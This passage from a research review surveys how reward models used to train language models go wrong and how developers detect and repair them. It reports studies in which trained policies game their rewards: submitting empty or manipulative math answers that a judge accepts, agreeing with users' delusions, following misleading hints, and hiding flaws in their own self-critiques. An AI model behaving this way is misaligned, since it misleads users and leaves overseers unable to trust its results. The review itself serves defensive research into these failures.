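Some biases appeared only for certain prompts. Turning an answer into a list had almost no effect on the score across a broad mix of prompts (0.02 points), but it added 2.3 points on requests for how-to guides. A test on mixed prompts would have missed this. The reward model's preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may also prefer lists in how-to guides.

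The search can easily miss features that are rare in the sampled responses. When the researchers added a bias to a reward model, the search was most likely to suggest it if the feature appeared in a moderate share of the responses. Varying earlier suggestions helps somewhat, since the triple-spacing bias began as a suggestion about typing errors. But a search that starts from an early policy's responses may still miss a trick that only a later policy uses.

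Other researchers have found biases with different methods:

- *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from 50 preference pairs. It keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model disagreed with people about the pair and if editing the feature in both directions changes the scores as predicted. Using human preferences avoids depending on another model's taste.
- Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to search for responses it misjudges, without a list of suspected biases.
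- Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five strong reward models. Known problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persisted, and the models were also sensitive to the order of answers and to the styles of particular language models.

Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy, and they warn that a policy might never learn the biases they found. For example, a policy that never writes triple spaces can't learn that they increase its reward.

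### Which flaws a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether such audits can predict what happens in training. They used language models to judge math answers and studied 14 known kinds of empty or manipulative answer that judges sometimes accept as correct. Before training, they measured how often the starting policy wrote each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of the two, multiplied by the number of responses per training step, the *exposure*:

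$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy writes it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

The training run used 256 responses per step. If the policy writes one kind of bad answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts half of them, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.5, or about 5 rewarded responses per step. If the policy writes another kind only 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of them, the exposure is about 0.7.

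The researchers trained a small Qwen policy with GRPO in 36 main runs with seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of those runs, and the flaw it exploited first always had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's writing rate alone identified it in 2. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of the two rates gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six. In another four runs, they blocked one flaw, and in three of these, exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first.

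A judge's accuracy on the policy's normal answers was a misleading guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs. It exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three runs, because that judge accepted fewer empty answers.

The policy exploited judges only on hard problems, where it rarely earned a reward legitimately. On those problems, the reward for a fake answer that a judge accepted stood out more from the rest of its group, so GRPO reinforced the answer about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy problems. Developers should probably audit the hardest prompts first.

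The predictions are impressive, but the researchers had to make the flaws common enough to exploit. The original policy wrote only 19 answers with these flaws in about 175,000. Before the main runs, the researchers fine-tuned it on data containing such answers, and policies without this preparation exploited none of the flaws in 300 steps. The researchers sampled 4,000 responses to measure each policy's habits. At the original rate, a sample of that size would contain none of the 14 flaws about two times in three. A developer whose policy is that unlikely to write a flaw can't estimate the policy's exposure to it from a small sample, though the policy might still find the flaw in a long run.

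Exposure also predicts only which flaw comes first. In several runs, the policy later switched to another flaw that the judge accepted more often. Measuring exposure again during training should help, because the policy's behavior will have changed.

### Optimizing a prompt first

All these probes require someone to name a suspected flaw, or a model to guess one from existing responses. Another approach optimizes against the reward in a form people can read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) keep the policy's weights fixed and optimize its system prompt, the written instructions it receives before each task. A strong language model reads some of the policy's responses and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions to increase the reward. After many rounds, the instructions describe in plain language what the reward favors.

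They tested this on three tasks whose rewards had known flaws. In one, the policy received a higher reward for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, but not for agreeing with those of skeptical users. In another, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the policy received a reward for following it. In the third, the policy had to criticize its own solution to a word puzzle, but received a higher reward for hiding the solution's flaws.

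When an optimized prompt made the policy exploit the reward often, the prompt usually described the trick explicitly. The same policy also learned to exploit the rewards when the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, but its written reasoning mentioned the trick less consistently. Removing the instructions that described the trick from the optimized prompts reduced the exploitation and improved performance on the intended task, so those instructions were a cause of the exploitation.

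Optimizing a prompt also takes far fewer responses from the policy than reinforcement learning, which needed about 20 to 160 times as many before its reward leveled off. A developer could optimize a prompt first, read it, and correct the reward before starting a reinforcement learning run.

But an optimized prompt can look harmless even when the reward is flawed. On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so training may find strategies that the prompt search misses. The models that rewrote the prompts also seemed to avoid suggesting exploits until the researchers explicitly asked for them. And a prompt doesn't need to mention a bad habit the policy already has. In an early version of the word puzzle, the policy rarely criticized itself whatever its instructions were, so the optimized prompts didn't need to tell it to hide flaws.

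The flaws in the three rewards were also simple to describe. A preference for a particular sentence rhythm or a vague literary tone might be much harder to put into instructions, and Biddulph and Carroll did not test the method on a reward model trained on human-written stories.

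## Keeping the reward model reliable as the policy moves

A developer who finds that the reward model misjudges the policy's current text can retrain it on that text, keep the policy closer to text the reward model judges accurately, or make the judgment easier.

### Collecting new labels and retraining

The oldest remedy is to sample responses from the current policy, have people compare them, and retrain the reward model on both the old and new pairs. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019, as did Bai and colleagues in 2022. Meta also collected new preference pairs in rounds for Llama 2, its 2023 chat model, as Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*.

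New labels on the policy's own outputs fill gaps in coverage, so a few can help more than many old ones. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 old pairs are polished, and the policy now writes polished text 90% of the time. Labeling 200 of its pairs adds 180 polished ones, which nearly triples their number with 20% more labels.

The new labels have to be accurate enough, though. Suppose 20 of the new pairs contain a trick that the policy has learned, and labelers pick the better response 60% of the time. There is a 13% chance that most of the labels on those pairs favor the trick, in which case retraining would reinforce it. With 100 such pairs, the chance falls to 2%. The developer also needs to keep some of the new pairs out of training, because it can't use the pairs it trained on to check whether the retraining worked.

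Retraining can also make the reward model misjudge cases it used to get right. *Reward Engine* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, uses a safeguard from software testing. It tests the reward on counterexamples before use, checks every repair against all the cases collected so far, and then freezes the reward during use.

### Adapting to new text with the old labels

Labeling every new batch is slow and expensive, so Dou and colleagues designed MetaRM, which adapts the reward model to new responses without new labels. They had noticed that as PPO training went on, the reward model gave different responses to the same prompt increasingly similar scores. They measure the spread of the scores of $k$ responses to one prompt by

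$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big)$$

With five responses, $J$ is 0.4 if all the scores are equal and approaches 0.8 as they move far apart. Each step of MetaRM works as follows:

1. Compute $J$ on unlabeled responses from the current policy.
2. Temporarily move the reward model's weights a little in the direction that raises $J$.
3. At these temporary weights, compute the ordinary loss on a batch of the original labeled pairs.
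4. Go back to the previous weights and update them with the gradient of that loss.

Roughly, this favors weights from which the new scores can spread apart without making the old labels fit worse.

The researchers alternated between adapting the reward model and training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. The table shows how often people preferred the policy's responses to those of the supervised model it started from, on 100 prompts per task. The remaining comparisons were ties or losses.

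| Round | Harmless dialogue | Helpful dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that MetaRM stops helping after three or four rounds. That may be true, but each series of results ends at its first decline, and with 100 prompts a decline of 4 to 8 points could easily be chance. People preferred the policy from the best round in 54–67% of comparisons and one trained with ordinary PPO in 5–27%. Picking the best round biases this comparison somewhat in MetaRM's favor.

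The experiment doesn't show that the adapted reward model ranks new responses more accurately. Its accuracy on the original kind of pair stayed about the same, and on new responses the researchers measured only the gaps between scores. Wider gaps can speed up training even if the ranking is no better, as Razin and colleagues found for reward variance. And if the policy's responses have become equally good, small gaps are correct, and MetaRM would train the reward model to exaggerate unimportant differences.

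### Training the reward model and the policy together

Another way to keep up with the policy is to update the reward model at every step. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, do this for agents that carry out tasks in many steps, such as operating a computer. A program checks whether the whole task succeeded, which gives an outcome $O$ of 1 or −1. The reward model is a language model that judges each step three times, voting 1 for progress and −1 for a mistake. The reward for a step, and the reward for each vote $S_j$ on it, are

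$$R = O + \frac{S_1+S_2+S_3}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{reward for vote } j = R \cdot S_j$$

The policy learns from the outcome and the votes, and the reward model learns to cast votes that agree with both. The full method also adjusts task difficulty to suit the policy. The table shows the reward model's accuracy at judging individual steps.

| What changes during training | Computer tasks: policy | Computer tasks: reward model | Text game: policy | Text game: reward model |
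|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 40.4% | 86.0% | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Policy | 48.3% | 86.0% | 51.1% | 47.0% |
| Policy and reward model | 49.6% | 88.7% | 55.6% | 52.4% |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1% | 91.3% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Updating the reward model improved the policy by 1.3 points on computer tasks (about 3 of 230 test tasks) and 4.5 points in the game (about 6 of 140). These gains are small enough to be noise. In a coding experiment, the reward model wrote tests for the policy's programs. Training the two together raised the share of correct tests from 28–44% to 73–86% on three benchmarks, but the policy's accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 1.2 points.

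Joint training can also leave an error uncorrected if the reward model makes it consistently. The update compares the three votes on a step. Suppose a run fails, and the votes on a bad step are 1, 1 and −1. Then $R$ is −0.67, the correct vote earns 0.67, the other two earn −0.67, and the reward model learns from its mistake. If all three votes are 1, they all earn the same, so the reward model learns nothing. A reward model that wrongly approves a certain kind of step 95% of the time will do so unanimously 86% of the time, and the update will not correct those mistakes. In the failed run, three votes of 1 also give the policy a reward of 0 for the bad step, instead of the −2 it would get from three votes of −1.

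The outcome check limits the damage in these experiments, but stories and advice have no such check. If a reward model trains mainly on its own judgments or the policy's, both models can develop the same error while their agreement and the reward rise. The reward curve also becomes hard to interpret, because the scores at step 100 and step 500 come from different versions of the reward model. To detect a shared error, a developer needs labels from a source independent of both models, on current responses that neither model trains on.

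### KL budgets and early stopping

A developer can limit how far the policy moves instead of updating the reward model to follow it. A *KL budget* is a maximum KL divergence from the starting policy. When the policy reaches it, the developer stops training or raises the KL penalty. *Early stopping* ends the run when a gold evaluator's score stops rising.

A KL budget adds almost no computation, since training already computes the divergence, but the developer has to know how large to make it. A pilot run with a smaller policy might help, since Gao and colleagues tested two policy sizes and found that both reached their best quality at almost the same divergence.

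Early stopping measures quality more directly but requires more testing. The policies that Yang and colleagues trained with rubrics would have avoided their later decline if training had stopped at the peak, but for the largest policy, reaching that peak on medical questions took about 12 tests of 1,000 answers each. Telling a real decline from noise takes several more tests, so the developer also has to save earlier versions of the policy to go back to.

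Both methods get better use out of a flawed reward model without fixing it. A KL budget can also fail if the reward model has rare, extreme errors, because the policy can reach those without moving far. Neither method closes the gap between human-written and model-written text, which exists before training starts. New labels on model-written stories would help more, as would training pairs like those of Xia and colleagues, which contrast human and machine text with similar wording.

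### Pessimism

A KL penalty treats all unfamiliar text alike. *Pessimism* holds the policy back only where the reward model is uncertain, by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the average score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - k\,u(x,y)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score from several reward models, $u$ is the standard deviation of their scores, and $k$ sets the degree of caution. InfoRM's distance or a prediction error can replace $u$.

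Suppose five reward models score two responses:

| | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Pessimistic score ($k = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| Response B | 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 2.34 |

A has the higher average, but B has the higher pessimistic score for any $k$ above 0.35. Choosing B is right if A scores well only because two of the models overrate it. If A is better, choosing B loses half a point. The pessimistic score also can't correct an error that all five models share.

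Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use uncertainty differently. They leave the score alone and multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its score:

$$\text{penalized reward} = r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

Doubling the probability of a response then carries a penalty of 0.7 points if the variance of its score is 1, and 2.8 points if it is 4. In a simulation with three possible responses, the worst one had the most uncertain score. A policy optimized without accounting for the uncertainty had a 39% chance of ending up worse than choosing at random. Using the variance reduced this chance to 0.15%.

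They also tested the variance-aware method on language models, training 80 policies with it and 80 with ordinary PPO in each of seven settings. In one setting, ten small reward models supplied the scores for GPT-2, and a larger reward model served as the true reward. With ordinary PPO, 29% of the policies ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% with the variance-aware method. In the other six settings, the variance-aware method lowered this share by 5 to 29 percentage points. The average true reward didn't differ significantly in any of them.

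Variance-aware training therefore prevented bad runs without improving the typical one, which is useful to a developer who can train only once. A developer with several runs and a good gold evaluator might do better with ordinary PPO, because its results have the same average but a wider spread, so the best run is usually better.

The benefit also depends on how much the uncertainty varies between responses. If every response is equally uncertain, the method is an ordinary KL penalty. When the researchers had a judge score responses from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 100, the uncertainties became more alike. Ordinary PPO's results then varied 1.8 times as much as the variance-aware ones, down from 4.5 times.

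The test was also easier than real training because, in six of the seven settings, the reward errors averaged zero by design. A language model gave each response a range of plausible scores. The training reward was a random draw from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The theory also assumes that errors average zero, but the most damaging errors in reward models, such as a preference for length, do not average out.

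### Comparing with a reference response

An ordinary reward model scores a response using only the prompt and the response itself. The task is easier with a good answer for comparison. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained POLAR, a reward model that scores a response by comparing it with a reference response to the same prompt.

Most of the training requires no human labels. The researchers sampled responses from many language models and trained POLAR to give a higher score to two responses from the same model than to two from different models:

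$$-\log\sigma\big(r(A_1, A_2) - r(A_1, B)\big)$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ come from one model and $B$ from another. A shorter second stage teaches it what people care about. People rank three responses from the same policy, the best becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst.

On a benchmark of ranked answers, with the best answer as the reference, the 7-billion-parameter version ranked the second-best answer above the third-best 81.0% of the time for science and technical questions and 85.5% for creative writing. The best of five other reward models scored 54.8% and 57.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the other models were not trained to use a reference. However, the researchers also tried adding the reference to those models' prompts and kept whichever result was better.

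The training results separate the effects more clearly. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy in several ways and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Imitating the reference responses | 56.4 |
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 59.7 |
| PPO with a reward model that uses references, without pretraining | 60.8 |
| PPO with full POLAR | 63.2 |

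The references account for 1.0 point of POLAR's lead over the ordinary reward model, and the pretraining accounts for 2.4. Pretraining may help because it covers text from a wide range of language models, which would otherwise require a huge number of labels. Pretraining had little effect on accuracy in preference tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed most of its value.

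During pretraining, POLAR also learns to recognize which model wrote a response. Such authorship cues misled one of the story reward models that Xia and colleagues trained. POLAR's second stage should counteract reliance on these cues, because all three responses it ranks come from the same policy, so authorship can't explain the ranking.

The main drawback is that every training prompt needs a good reference. A strong language model can write the references, but the policy may then learn that model's mistakes. References also suit some tasks better than others. Most correct solutions to a math problem have a lot in common, but an excellent story may have little in common with the reference, so a reward model that compares the two could score the story too low.

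### What DeepSeek and Moonshot use now

Some leading laboratories have replaced scalar reward models with language models that judge responses against written criteria. DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks with checkable answers. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says that for other tasks the company has replaced scalar reward models with a generative judge guided by rubrics. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek says this takes few human labels because the model can apply its own reasoning to the evaluation.

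When the same model is both policy and judge, the judge can't fall behind the policy in ability, and the policy's text is never unfamiliar to it. But if the model has learned something false, it may write the false claim as the policy and accept it as the judge. The report describes the scoring as "highly robust" but gives no figures to support this.

DeepSeek also limits which training stages the judge's errors can directly affect. It trains specialist models with reinforcement learning, then combines more than ten of them by training a final model to match their output probabilities on responses that the final model generates. No reward model scores the final model at this stage, so this training can't teach it to exploit new errors, though it can inherit habits that the specialists learned by exploiting the judge.

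Moonshot, another Chinese company, also uses rubrics. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the model in *Kimi K2* (2025) critiques its own responses in pairs against a rubric. In *Kimi K3* (2026), an agent acting as judge writes a rubric and then ranks the candidate responses in a tournament of paired comparisons. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that none of these reports says whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and that the Kimi K2 report leaves better handling of uncertainty to future work.

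Some evidence favors comparing responses over scoring them one by one. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two language models judge descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings both ways, and both judges were more accurate when they compared. The stronger judge gave so many scores of 0 and 9 that half of the pairs it scored were tied, but it almost never tied two descriptions when ranking them. Judging chatbot answers is a different task, but coarse scores would produce ties there too.

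A single rubric rarely suits every prompt. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write a separate rubric for each research question. Policies trained with these rubrics wrote better reports than policies trained with general rubrics written by people or with rubrics from GPT-5. The model learned to write rubrics from human preference data, so its rubrics can inherit flaws in that data.

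*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also lists GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the models whose developers use rubric-like criteria, but notes that companies often document these methods only partially. We therefore know several laboratories have moved away from relying on a fixed scalar reward model, but not how much more reliable their new judges are. The policies that Yang and colleagues trained with rubrics also learned to exploit their grader.

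### When the remedies fail

Each remedy depends on something that may be missing. The table shows how the main ones cope with three common problems.

| Remedy | Training data lack a kind of response | Labels are noisy | Labelers and reward model share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels and retraining | Works if the policy writes such responses often enough to sample | Needs many more labels | Teaches the error more precisely |
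| Joint training | Works if something outside the loop checks the results | Works if outcomes replace the labels | Reinforces the error unless outcomes expose it |
| KL budget or early stopping | Works if the data cover the starting policy's text | Makes a decline harder to detect | Only limits how far the policy exploits the error |
| Pessimism | Works if the uncertainty is higher for such responses | Can mistake disagreement between people for unfamiliar text | No effect, because the reward models agree |
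| Reference response | Works if the reference is good | Pretraining helps, since it needs no labels | Fails if the reference contains the error |
| Judge with a rubric | Works if the rubric covers what matters | Needs few labels | Fails if the rubric or the judge has the same blind spot |

Shared errors are the hardest to fix because more data and more caution don't help. Suppose labelers prefer an answer with an invented reference 70% of the time because they don't look it up. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the reward model's estimate of that 70% preference more precise. The developer has to change how answers are judged, for example by giving labelers time and tools to look up each reference, or by having a program check that it exists.
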